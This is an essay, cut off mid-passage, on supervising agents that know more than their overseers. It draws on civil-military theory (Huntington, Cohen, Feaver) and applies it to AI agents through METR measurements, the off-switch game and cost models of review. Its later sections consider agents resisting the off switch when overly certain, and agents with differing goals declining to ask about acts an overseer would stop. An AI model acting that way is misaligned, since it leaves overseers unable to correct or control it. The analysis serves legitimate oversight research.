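# Supervising an agent that knows more than its overseer, in war and in AI

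## Overseers who know less than those they supervise

People in authority often supervise others who understand the work better than they do. The overseer (economists say "principal") is the person or body that gives a task and answers for the result. The agent is the soldier, military service or AI system that carries it out. As president, Abraham Lincoln had to direct professional generals through a civil war and decide whether to let a campaign go ahead. He had served for about a month in a frontier campaign without hearing a shot fired in anger, Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, told PBS NewsHour. A software engineer is in a similar position when deciding whether to accept an AI coding agent's repair to a very large program, if the engineer could not have written the repair and cannot easily follow it.

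An overseer's authority does not depend on knowing more than the agent. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, two scholars of civil-military relations, write in a 2021 article that soldiers "are the agents, not the principals", and that elected civilians "have a right to be wrong". The National Defense University includes the article in a reader for senior American officers. Its argument establishes that civilians decide, but does not help them decide well.

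An overseer can fail to stop a harmful act or fault (a miss) or wrongly stop or change a sound act (a false veto). Close supervision means checking and correcting the agent's plans and actions during the work. It should prevent some misses, but an overseer who understands little and intervenes often will also produce false vetoes. Loose supervision means setting aims and limits, then judging the agent by results. This avoids most false vetoes, but many misses are discovered late. It is hard to say whether close supervision still does more good than harm once the agent is more competent than the overseer.

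### The knowledge gap and the goal gap

An agent can know more than its overseer in facts, in skill or in judgement. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and methods for applying them to new questions. He distinguishes these experts from violinists and billiards players, whose expertise is a skill, though he admits that the distinction is not sharp. Judgement, the third kind, is the ability to choose well when the facts are incomplete and the goods at stake conflict.

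During the Second World War, Winston Churchill's government had to consider raising the speed of transatlantic convoys by two knots. Ships in a faster convoy would be safer, but those too slow to keep up would lose their place in it and face greater risks. The Royal Navy knew the facts about shipping and how to run convoys, but deciding how much risk Britain should accept, when every shipload counted towards its survival, required judgement. In a 2002 article in JFQ, an American military journal, Cohen argues that politicians' judgement on such matters is very likely better than their generals'.

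The knowledge gap is how far the agent exceeds the overseer in any of these respects. The goal gap is how far the agent's goals differ from the overseer's. Either can exist without the other. A patient with no medical training, whose surgeon cares only about her recovery, faces a wide knowledge gap and no goal gap. If the patient is instead an equally good surgeon, and the colleague treating her earns a fee for every operation, there is no knowledge gap, but he has a reason to recommend surgery she does not need. An explanation or a second opinion helps the untrained patient, while the trained one would do better to change how her colleague is paid. An overseer is worst off when both gaps are present, because someone who cannot follow the work also has trouble seeing what it is really for.

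### Huntington and Cohen on civilian control

The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the classic case for loose supervision in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued for "objective control", under which civilians should keep soldiers out of politics and give a professional officer corps as much freedom as possible in military matters. Feaver and Kohn describe this as an exchange in which officers submit to civilian direction and civilians respect a division of responsibility. Civilians decide whom to fight and when, how much to spend and which weapons to buy, while officers decide how to fight. American military schools still teach the theory, which Feaver and Kohn say succeeded partly because it described what officers already believed.

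Cohen calls it the "normal" theory and explains it through a comparison with surgery. The patient may refuse the operation or choose another surgeon, but should not pick the scalpel. The idea is much older than Huntington. In 168 BC the consul Lucius Aemilius, about to leave for a war in Macedonia, told the Roman Senate that he would take advice from military experts and from people on the spot. Anyone else with an opinion could come along, and Aemilius would provide the passage, a horse and a tent. (The historian Livy records that an unusually large number of senators went.)

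This position has considerable merit. The wider the knowledge gap, the more likely an overseer's correction is to make a plan worse. Huntington's officers also have a professional ethic and no political career to pursue, which should keep the goal gap small. If both points hold, watching the agent closely achieves very little.

In *Supreme Command*, Cohen (2003) replies that the great war leaders succeeded because they did what the normal theory forbids. His cases are Lincoln, Churchill, Georges Clemenceau, who led France at the end of the First World War, and David Ben-Gurion, who led Israel in the war of 1948. All four asked about tactics, equipment and the design of campaigns, and took a close interest in which officers held command. Cohen calls their practice the "unequal dialogue", in which civilians and officers speak bluntly to each other in private throughout the war, and nobody doubts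 that the civilian has the last word.

Cohen writes in JFQ that the four leaders rarely gave their generals direct orders or overruled them. Churchill thought it almost always foolish for a politician to dictate military action, but held that "it is always right to probe". The main tool of the unequal dialogue is the probing question, whose answer lets someone less expert detect an error or a gap in an expert's case.

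Cohen thinks the dialogue has to continue after the fighting starts, for several reasons. War is political even in details such as the convoys. Generals also disagree among themselves, and civilians cannot leave a decision to the experts when the experts are split. Clemenceau, for example, had to arbitrate between his two senior generals, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain, over how to fight a defensive battle. Finally, officers who rise in peacetime may turn out too narrow, too indecisive or too tolerant for war, and Cohen thinks civilians can discover this only by arguing with them.

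Cohen's most interesting argument is against comparing generals with surgeons. A senior surgeon has performed many operations, but a general leading an army in a major war has usually never done that job before. In a review of *Supreme Command*, van Tol (2003) quotes Cohen's conclusion that such a general is no less a "novice in making the great decisions of war" than the civilians are. On this view, the general still has far more knowledge and skill than the civilians, but much of the advantage in judgement disappears at the highest level. This is a strong argument against automatic deference to generals, but a weaker one for preferring the civilian's judgement, since two novices may both be wrong. For that, Cohen needs his further claim that the great decisions are political, or something like Ben-Gurion's view that they require an open mind and common sense, which any normal person has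 to some degree.

The obvious objection is that Cohen chose leaders who succeeded. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, he apologises at the start of the book for his "hero worship". An interviewer on PBS NewsHour said Cohen could hand-pick brilliant statesmen who loved detail, and asked what happens to a country without such a leader. Cohen answered that the basic ideas still apply, because what he admires in Lincoln is the relentless common sense of asking what we are trying to do and how we are going to do it, which an average politician can also ask.

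The reply is only partly convincing. Elsewhere in the book, Cohen says his four leaders studied war as if it were their own profession and in many ways mastered it as well as their generals did. If so, they had closed much of the knowledge gap by the time their questions were most useful, and their success is weaker evidence about overseers who stay ignorant.

Cohen includes failures as well as successes, but the failures are cases of loose supervision. President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, picked bombing targets in North Vietnam, yet according to the JFQ article they never questioned the assumptions behind the ground war in the South, and they left General William Westmoreland in command for four years. A fair test would also include a leader who supervised closely and lost, which the book lacks.

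The Iraq war may have supplied one. According to an essay in the Claremont Review of Books, Cohen judged in an afterword of September 2003 that the invasion's planning had followed the model of the unequal dialogue. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had pushed the theatre commander, General Tommy Franks, towards a fast attack with a ground force about two-fifths the size of the one that fought Iraq in 1991. Baghdad fell quickly. Some critics had warned that the force was too small for the occupation, and Cohen's afterword noted that American troops had seemed unprepared when order collapsed. By 2005 he was saying that he had not known "just how incompetent we would be" at what followed.

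The essay observes that the unequal dialogue should have raised the neglected questions about the occupation. So either close supervision took place and missed the largest problem of the war, or it did not take place and Cohen could not tell at the time. Neither reading refutes his theory, and the essay counts in its favour that President George W. Bush insisted on the reinforcement of 2007 against much opposition in the Pentagon. But Iraq suggests that an overseer can question an agent hard for months and still ask about the wrong things.

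### How a novice can judge an expert

An overseer who cannot judge a plan on its merits may still be able to judge the expert who proposed it. Goldman asks how a novice with no reliable opinions on a subject can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, the experts' interests, and their track records. An overseer often supervises a single agent rather than two rivals, but the same evidence bears on how far to trust it.

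Arguments give a novice limited help in judging experts, because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't check. But a debate also shows the novice how each side performs. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and the other never offers one in return, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even without knowing whether any single rebuttal was correct. Goldman warns against reading much into quickness and polish, which a witness can acquire through coaching. It can also take some expertise to tell a real rebuttal from a confident but irrelevant reply.

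The agreement of other experts seems a safer guide, and Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory when it is worthless. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the event that one expert believes it, and *Y* the event that a second expert believes it too. On learning of both beliefs, the novice should multiply the odds on *H* by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

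The left-hand fraction is the weight of the first expert's opinion, and the right-hand fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second expert follows the first blindly, the right-hand fraction is 1 and adds nothing. It is also 1 if the second expert agrees with the first 40 per cent of the time whether *H* is true or false. The second opinion counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

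Some invented numbers show how much independence between experts matters. Suppose that each expert believes *H* with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that the novice starts at even odds. One expert who believes *H* raises the novice's confidence to 80 per cent. A second who reached the same view independently raises it to about 94 per cent. A hundred blind followers of the first expert leave it at 80 per cent. Independent experts can still talk to each other. A second expert who hears the first one's reasons, looks for flaws that the first never considered and still agrees has added evidence. Ten officers who learned one doctrine at one school, or ten copies of one AI model, may provide little more evidence than one.

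Appraisals by people who assess experts include degrees, ratings and professional licences. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement among experts, because an institution certifies candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts it considers fundamental. If a whole field shares an error, it will certify people who share that error. Military promotion is an appraisal of this sort, and Cohen's complaint about peacetime generals is in effect that promotion boards assessed the wrong qualities.

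Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest to obtain, and it bears more on the goal gap than on the knowledge gap. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows no oncology can use that comparison. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to notice, because there is no unbiased expert to compare with.

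Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can judge them without knowing the subject, because a statement that is beyond the novice at one time can be obvious later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether the forecast was right. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the fault can see that the car runs after the mechanic's repair. Someone who repeatedly gives such answers in advance, where guessing would nearly always fail, must have knowledge that the onlookers lack.

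This test works poorly in war. Major wars are rare, and commanders fight few of them. Luck also plays a large part in each, so, as Cohen remarks in JFQ, able generals sometimes lose and incapable ones sometimes win. Generals may be novices at the highest level of war, but their overseers also have little of the evidence that Goldman values most.

Each method of supervision draws on some of this evidence. Probing questions bring out the agent's arguments. An outside expert, someone who has the relevant knowledge but neither belongs to the agent's organisation nor depends on it, can agree or disagree more independently and usually has different interests. A red team, a group assigned to find flaws in a plan or system or to play the adversary against it, attacks the arguments and sometimes produces a small track record of its own. Loose supervision depends almost entirely on track records, so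 it is a reasonable choice where results come quickly and the overseer can withstand a bad one.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents are easier to test than generals, since an evaluator can give the same model hundreds of tasks and count the successes. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reports each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours.

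A model with a horizon of 16 hours outmatches an overseer who lacks the skill for the task. It does not necessarily know more than a skilled overseer, who can do the same task but may need two working days to check one result by redoing it. Partly for this reason, researchers on scalable oversight look for methods that let weaker supervisors, human or AI, judge the work of stronger AI systems. However, a model still fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work and have clear measures of success, so they test skill much more than the ability to judge which task is worth doing.

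Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic also sells Claude and used its own models to make the ratings, so by Goldman's test of interests, someone without a stake in the answer needs to make a separate count.

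## Deciding how closely to supervise

An overseer usually has to decide how closely to supervise before seeing how the agent will behave, and the agent then adjusts to that decision. Feaver modelled this interaction between American civilians and soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003), using principal-agent theory from economics. He argues that soldiers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

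### Feaver's model of working and shirking

In the model, soldiers "work" when they pursue what the civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences instead, however energetically. An officer shirks, for example, by staying up all night inflating casualty estimates so that the president will drop an intervention. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, also counts foot-dragging and leaks meant to undercut a policy as shirking. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether the model suits Africa's new democracies, compares the problem to taking a car to a mechanic. The owner doesn't know what is wrong with the car, and the mechanic profits from the most expensive repair.

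The civilians move first and choose how closely to supervise the soldiers. The more burdensome close supervision, or intrusive monitoring, is, the less of it they choose. The soldiers then decide whether to work or shirk. If the civilians detect shirking, they decide whether to punish it. In most economic models, punishment is automatic, but Feaver makes it a choice because civilians may be too weak politically to punish a general.

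The soldiers' decision can be written as a simple inequality. Let *G* be what they gain by getting their own way, *d* the probability that civilians detect the shirking, *q* the probability that civilians punish what they detect, and *F* the harm the punishment does to the soldiers. They work if

$$G < d \times q \times F$$

Suppose that soldiers gain 10 from shirking (*G*), that the punishment is 40 (*F*), and that civilians punish half of the shirking they detect. If intrusive monitoring detects 80 per cent of shirking, the expected punishment is 16 and the soldiers work. If looser monitoring detects 30 per cent, the expected punishment is 6 and they shirk. If civilians punish only a fifth of what they detect, the expected punishment under intrusive monitoring falls to 6.4, so the soldiers shirk even though civilians detect most of it.

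The model represents the goal gap as *G*. If soldiers want exactly what the civilians want, *G* is zero and they work even when no one is watching. Huntington's objective control is therefore a special case of the model, in which a professional ethic keeps *G* small. According to *Agency Theory*, Feaver includes honour among the soldiers' preferences, along with certain policies and autonomy. Because soldiers value autonomy, civilians can easily reward them by relaxing monitoring or punish them by tightening it.

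Civilians can also choose from more than two levels of monitoring. They can select officers carefully and then leave them alone. They can rely on what Feaver calls "fire alarms", meaning journalists, think tanks or rival services with their own reasons to report trouble. "Police patrols", such as audits, compulsory reports and hearings, are more intrusive. Civilians can also write the operational plans and rules of engagement themselves, or take back authority they had delegated.

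Feaver uses the model to explain why American soldiers mostly obeyed during the Cold War and resisted more in the 1990s. As Owens summarises the argument, civilians and soldiers disagreed widely in the Cold War, but intrusive monitoring was fairly easy and soldiers thought punishment likely. Officers remembered that President Harry Truman, though unpopular, had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a popular hero. In the 1990s the disagreement grew wider. A 1986 law had also made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff more powerful, and General Colin Powell, who held the post, was popular and politically skilled. President Bill Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the military, so officers did not expect him to punish them, and soldiers shirked even though civilians monitored them intrusively.

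The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its neat fit suggests. Nobody can directly observe how likely officers thought punishment was. Researchers may infer from the shirking that officers thought it unlikely, but that is circular, because this belief is supposed to explain the shirking. The level of monitoring is also open to dispute. Owens reports Feaver's finding that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but then himself claims that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years.

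Feaver also treats civilians as a single overseer, although American soldiers answer to both the president and Congress. Many scholars expect that when the two disagree, soldiers will gain freedom by playing one against the other. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, examined three disputes involving the Air Force and found that the service did not reliably gain. In 2013, for example, the Air Force proposed to retire the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, and estimated that this would save $4.2 billion by 2019. President Barack Obama supported the plan, but Congress, which controlled the money, prohibited it by law. Most of the 33 members who wrote to object had Air Force bases in their states or districts. The overseer may have been protecting local jobs, so close supervision can also introduce a goal gap that comes from the overseer.

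The knowledge gap plays a smaller role in Feaver's model. It lowers *d*, because civilians who don't understand the work have trouble noticing when soldiers depart from their instructions. But the model is mainly about getting soldiers to do what civilians ask, even when it is foolish. *Agency Theory* quotes the view that a republic is better served "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking". That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but an overseer choosing how often to intervene also needs to know how much harm the foolish instructions will do.

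### What close supervision costs

Supervision takes the overseer's time. An engineer who can check only two or three of an AI agent's long tasks a week will fall behind if the agent finishes many more. Supervision also takes the agent's time. *Obstructive monitoring*, an economics article, notes that regulators often require firms to provide documentation or slow production so inspectors can verify that the firms are following the rules. Delay can matter much more in war, since an attack approved a day late may meet an enemy who has moved or dug in.

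An overseer who supervises closely may also reject a sound plan because it looks strange, or change one part without realising that another part depends on it.

Close supervision can also weaken the agent's initiative. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his recommendation, because choosing without information would be worse. The boss always has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority whenever he alone is informed.

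Let *E* be the probability that the boss becomes informed, and *b* the subordinate's benefit when his favourite project goes ahead. If we leave aside the cost of his effort, each increase in his own chance of becoming informed is worth

$$(1-E)\,b$$

per unit to him. His discoveries affect the outcome only when the boss has made none, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to investigate. If her chance of becoming informed rises from 20 to 80 per cent, his return on effort falls by three-quarters. This is expensive for her if he was the one better placed to find the answer. An overseer may even gain from being visibly too busy to interfere.

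The argument that close supervision reduces initiative assumes that the agent finds investigation burdensome and cares whose project wins. Officers plainly do, but an AI agent might work just as hard when it knows someone will check its work. There is therefore more reason to worry about lost initiative in soldiers than in AI.

Heavy supervision can also narrow the advice an overseer gets. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes research by the political scientist Risa Brooks. Brooks argues that countries assess strategy best when civilians are dominant and agree with the military about most things, and worst when the two share power and disagree. Planning for the occupation of Iraq in 2003 fell in between, because civilians were dominant but disagreed with the military about Rumsfeld's reforms. Brooks concludes that the civilians'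 oversight gave them more information and a clear way to reach decisions, but also cut short the dialogue and narrowed the range of advice.

This helps resolve the puzzle that Iraq posed for Cohen's theory. If officers learn that disagreement is unwelcome, civilians can supervise closely without having the unequal dialogue that Cohen recommends. Owens reported in 2003 that officers already believed Rumsfeld wanted "yes-men" around him. Discouraging disagreement does the most harm when the overseer knows less than the agent, because often only the agent can point out what the overseer has missed.

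### When monitoring gets cheaper

On Feaver's account, civilians should monitor the military more intrusively as doing so becomes easier. Satellites, drones and live video let a president follow an operation abroad in ways that earlier presidents could not. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that this changes what soldiers bargain over. As officers see their autonomy disappearing, tacit bargaining over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis should become more common. Their comparison of limited uses of force from different technological eras supports the idea.

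The result may mean that an officer who expects constant supervision during an operation has more reason to settle its terms beforehand. If he can't quietly adapt the plan once the fighting starts, he may press for a larger force at the outset. Better monitoring would then move the contest between officers and civilians to an earlier stage, when the civilians have to judge how many troops the mission needs, a question officers know much more about.

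Easier monitoring may also change which operations a president chooses. Chávez and Gannon (2023), in *Fighting in the War Room*, point out that a president can't direct how ground troops enter an enemy-held city but can order a cruise missile or drone strike. They studied American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more advanced technology. The relationship held after they accounted for several features of the operations and for differences between campaigns. They argue that unpopular presidents want fewer casualties and more control over how the operation looks.

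Their opening example is from August 1998, when the United States fired cruise missiles at al Qaeda targets in Sudan and Afghanistan. Clinton had told a general that commandos jumping out of helicopters would frighten al Qaeda more than any missile. One case can't show why he used missiles, and presidential disapproval may coincide with other factors that affect the choice of weapons. But the pattern suggests that an overseer may favour the option that is easiest to supervise over the one most likely to work.

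More information can even make the overseer worse off. Zhu (2018) analyses contracts in which the principal can punish the agent, and finds that some improvements in monitoring reduce the agent's effort. This happens when the new information is weak evidence of what the agent did but strongly affects incentives. Such information creates a credibility problem, so the two sides agree in advance to limit the principal's power to punish, and the agent then makes less effort. The result applies to particular kinds of information, and most improvements in monitoring need not backfire. It still gives an overseer who knows less than the agent a reason for caution, because recording more of the agent's actions doesn't help the overseer tell good ones from bad.

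### The off-switch game

Feaver's soldiers may want something other than what the civilians want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the opposite case, a robot that wants only what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. Because their goals don't differ, the game isolates the question of whether the human's judgement is good enough to be worth consulting.

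The robot can immediately take an action whose value to the human is *U*, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to allow the action or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the human always allows good acts and stops bad ones, waiting is worth 5, because the possible loss of 6 becomes 0. If the robot is certain the act is worth +10, waiting and acting are worth the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when the human never errs, a robot that cares about her interests has no incentive to disable the switch, and that it prefers to leave the switch working if it is unsure whether the act is good or bad.

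This changes if the human makes mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler probably couldn't recognise a fault, let alone respond sensibly. When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

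$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an act of value *U*, *π′* is the rate at which that probability rises as the act gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The right-hand term is the value her overrides would lose if they were random. The left-hand term is the value they add because they depend on how good the act is, and it is larger when the robot is less certain. An overseer is therefore worth consulting when the agent is unsure and her approval is a good guide to which acts are better.

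Later work agrees that uncertainty is essential when the human is fallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) modelled a robot that estimates human preferences from what the human communicates, and found that if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to accept correction from an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found in simulations that making the robot defer sacrificed more value when it had more acts to choose from, which suggests that oversight sacrifices more value as decisions become more complicated.

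In their model, the human makes most of her mistakes in unimportant cases and very few when the stakes are high. This is a sensible assumption about a person judging her own preferences, since she is unlikely to be wrong about whether she wants to keep her house. It is much less sensible about someone judging technical work, because a civilian may approve a disastrous plan as readily as a slightly inferior one if the flaw in both lies in logistics that the civilian doesn't understand.

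### When a review repays its cost

The same structure can show when an overseer should review an agent's acts. Suppose a good act is worth +10, a bad act is worth −50, and 10 per cent of acts are bad. A stopped act is worth 0, as in the off-switch game. Each review subtracts 1 from the total, and the overseer errs at the same rate *e* on good and bad acts, whatever the stakes.

Without review, an act is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. With review, the good acts that the overseer allows add 9(1 − *e*), the bad acts it allows subtract 5*e*, and the review itself subtracts 1, for a total of 8 − 14*e*. Review is therefore worthwhile if the overseer's error rate, *e*, is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent.

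Now suppose the agent improves until only 1 per cent of its acts are bad. An unreviewed act is then worth 9.4 on average. Even a flawless overseer, who stops every bad act and no good ones, lowers the value to 8.9, because each review subtracts 1 and prevents only 0.5 of harm on average. Close supervision that made sense when the agent was worse is now wasteful.

But more capable agents often get more dangerous work. If the rare bad act causes a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, an unreviewed act is worth −40.1 on average, so the agent is not worth using without review. With review, the value is 8.9 − 59.9*e*, which is positive if *e* is below about 15 per cent. The overseer has to be about twice as accurate as at the start, even though the agent is ten times as reliable.

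| Share of acts that are bad | Cost of a bad act | Value without review | Value with review | Review pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 4 | 8 − 14*e* | *e* is below about 29% |
| 1% | 50 | 9.4 | 8.9 − 10.4*e* | never |
| 1% | 5,000 | −40.1 | 8.9 − 59.9*e* | *e* is below about 15% |

A single error rate hides an important difference between overseers. Some approve nearly everything, and others stop anything unfamiliar. Let *m* be the share of bad acts that the overseer misses and *v* the share of good acts that the overseer wrongly stops. Let *p* be the share of acts that are bad, *L* the loss from a bad act, *g* the gain from a good one and *c* the cost of a review. Review is better than leaving the agent alone if

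$$pL(1-m) > (1-p)\,g\,v + c$$

The left side is the harm the overseer prevents, and the right side is the good work the overseer blocks plus the effort of reviewing. With the original agent, review is still worthwhile if the overseer misses almost 80 per cent of bad acts but never vetoes a good one. An overseer who wrongly stops 30 per cent of good acts must catch about three-quarters of the bad ones for review to be worthwhile. False vetoes do a great deal of damage at these stakes because good acts are nine times as common as bad ones.

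When a bad act does 5,000 units of harm, misses matter far more. If 1 per cent of the agent's acts are bad and the overseer misses 5 per cent of those, raising the false-veto rate from 10 to 50 per cent lowers the value of a reviewed act from 5.4 to about 1.5, but the agent is still worth using. If the overseer stops only 10 per cent of good acts but misses 30 per cent of bad ones, the value is about −7. For acts with catastrophic failures, an overseer who vetoes too many good acts is therefore much better than one who lets too many bad ones through.

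### When the overseer falls behind

So far the overseer's error rates have stayed the same while the agent improved. There is reason to expect misses to rise with the knowledge gap, although whether smarter agents are harder to manage is an empirical question. An improving agent will probably stop making obvious errors before subtle ones, so the overseer will miss a larger share of the errors that remain, even without becoming less skilled.

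Suppose that a bad act again does 50 units of harm and that the overseer always stops 10 per cent of good acts. At the start, 10 per cent of acts are bad and the overseer misses 10 per cent of them, so review adds 2.6 to the average value of an act. Later, 5 per cent are bad and the overseer misses 30 per cent of those, so review lowers the average value by 0.2. When only 2 per cent are bad and the overseer misses 60 per cent of them, review lowers it by about 1.6. There is less harm to prevent and the overseer prevents a smaller share of it, but the overseer still stops good acts and review still uses resources.

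When bad acts can be catastrophic, the danger depends mostly on *p* × *m*, the share of all acts that are bad and get past the overseer. For a loss of 5,000 and a false-veto rate of 10 per cent, this share has to stay below about 0.16 per cent for the agent to be worth using. If the agent's bad acts become half as common but the overseer misses twice as large a share of them, the danger stays the same. A report that the agent has become more reliable would therefore falsely reassure the overseer unless someone had also measured the miss rate, for instance by planting faults and counting how many the overseer finds.

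An overseer can also review only some of an agent's acts. For the earlier agent, with 1 per cent bad acts and a loss of 50 from each, reviewing every act is never worthwhile. But suppose the agent flags 5 per cent of its acts as doubtful, and these include 80 per cent of the bad ones. An overseer who reviews only the flagged acts, misses a fifth of the bad ones among them and wrongly stops a tenth of the good ones makes a small gain of about 0.23 per act, whereas a flawless overseer who reviews every act loses 0.5.

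*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step the agent chooses to act or to ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or to oversee. The human can change the act only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' rewards, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human. They don't expect these conditions to hold naturally, so they treat them as a specification for designers to meet.

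They tested the idea in a simple simulated grid where an agent's usual route ran through lava. The simulated human did not know the agent's destination and could only pick at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and the agent completed its task without entering it. In a more realistic test, one language model played an agent using software tools and another played the human, and the method reduced safety violations.

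The grid result is encouraging for an overseer who knows less than the agent. The simulated human could not have planned the route, but only needed to recognise lava. Civilians may likewise be unable to design a bombing campaign but still recognise that a target is next to a hospital. However, many bad acts don't look dangerous to a novice, and the method relies on the agent to ask. An agent with a large goal gap may have a reason not to ask about the acts the overseer would stop.

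### Deterrence, learning and unknown risks

The break-even calculation treats the share of bad acts as fixed, but Feaver's model implies that it may depend on supervision. Suppose that 1 per cent of a supervised agent's acts are bad, but that 5 per cent would be if the overseer stopped looking. The result is then 8.9 with flawless review and 7.0 with no review, so review is worthwhile after all. An overseer who looked only at the low rate of bad acts would cancel the reviews that kept it low. Random checks on a small share of acts may provide much of this deterrence with far less effort, if the agent fears the consequences of being caught.

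Review also teaches the overseer, much as study and questioning taught Cohen's four leaders. Reviewing can be worthwhile for a while even when its drawbacks outweigh its immediate benefits, if the miss rate falls as a result. An overseer who stops reviewing can also lose the ability to do it.

The calculation leaves out legitimacy. Feaver's claim that civilians have the right to be wrong implies that a democracy may want elected leaders to review certain decisions even if the outcomes are slightly worse on average. This argument is strongest for decisions about war aims and acceptable risks, which belong to the public. It gives little support for having politicians make technical choices, such as which fuse to use in a bomb.

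The most serious difficulty is that nobody may know how often the agent's acts are bad. If the loss from a bad act is 5,000 times the burden of a review, even a flawless review is worthwhile only if more than one act in 5,000 is bad. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that, an overseer would have to see about 15,000 acts in a row without a bad one. The overseer would also have to be able to recognise a bad act, and the later acts would have to resemble the earlier ones. Records of past overrides don't establish the rate, because people seldom find out what a vetoed act would have done. An AI agent that handles routine requests might build up a long enough record in a week, but a general commands far too few campaigns to do so.

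## Asking questions an expert cannot talk past

Reviewing an agent's acts is worthwhile only if the overseer catches enough of the bad ones. An overseer who knows less than the agent can rarely do this by inspecting the work unaided, and so has to ask probing questions. The overseer must be able to notice when a reply is wrong, incomplete or beside the point, but doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

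### Learning the language of the trade

The overseer must first learn enough to follow the argument. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. People acquire it by talking at length with practitioners. Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested his own interactional expertise. He and a physicist from the field answered the same questions, and nine researchers tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

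An overseer can manage with much less knowledge than the specialists have. It helps to know what they disagree about, which terms have a special meaning and roughly how large a normal figure is. The leaders Cohen admired learned this much by studying and by observing directly. Clemenceau, for example, often visited the front to see how his generals were performing.

Fluency doesn't prove that a speaker can do the work. Collins could talk like a physicist without being able to build a detector, and an agent may talk well about work it has done badly. The overseer therefore needs questions that the agent can't answer through fluency alone, such as what number a word like "likely" stands for, how a figure was counted, what happens if a plan's first assumption fails, and which test would expose the fault the overseer fears most.

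### How the Admiralty counted ships in 1917

In early 1917 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Britain could replace them. Convoys, groups of merchant ships escorted by warships, had protected trade in earlier wars. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, thought convoys unsuitable against submarines. Its staff argued in a January pamphlet that a submarine's chance of a successful attack rose with the number of ships sailing together.

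*Naval Operations, Vol. V* (Newbolt, 1931), the official history, reports that civilians had already questioned this view. At a meeting in November 1916, David Lloyd George, who became prime minister a month later, suggested sending a dozen merchant ships with three warships. Admiral John Jellicoe, soon to be the navy's professional head, answered that merchant ships could never keep close enough together for a few destroyers to screen them. Lloyd George could not judge whether this was true.

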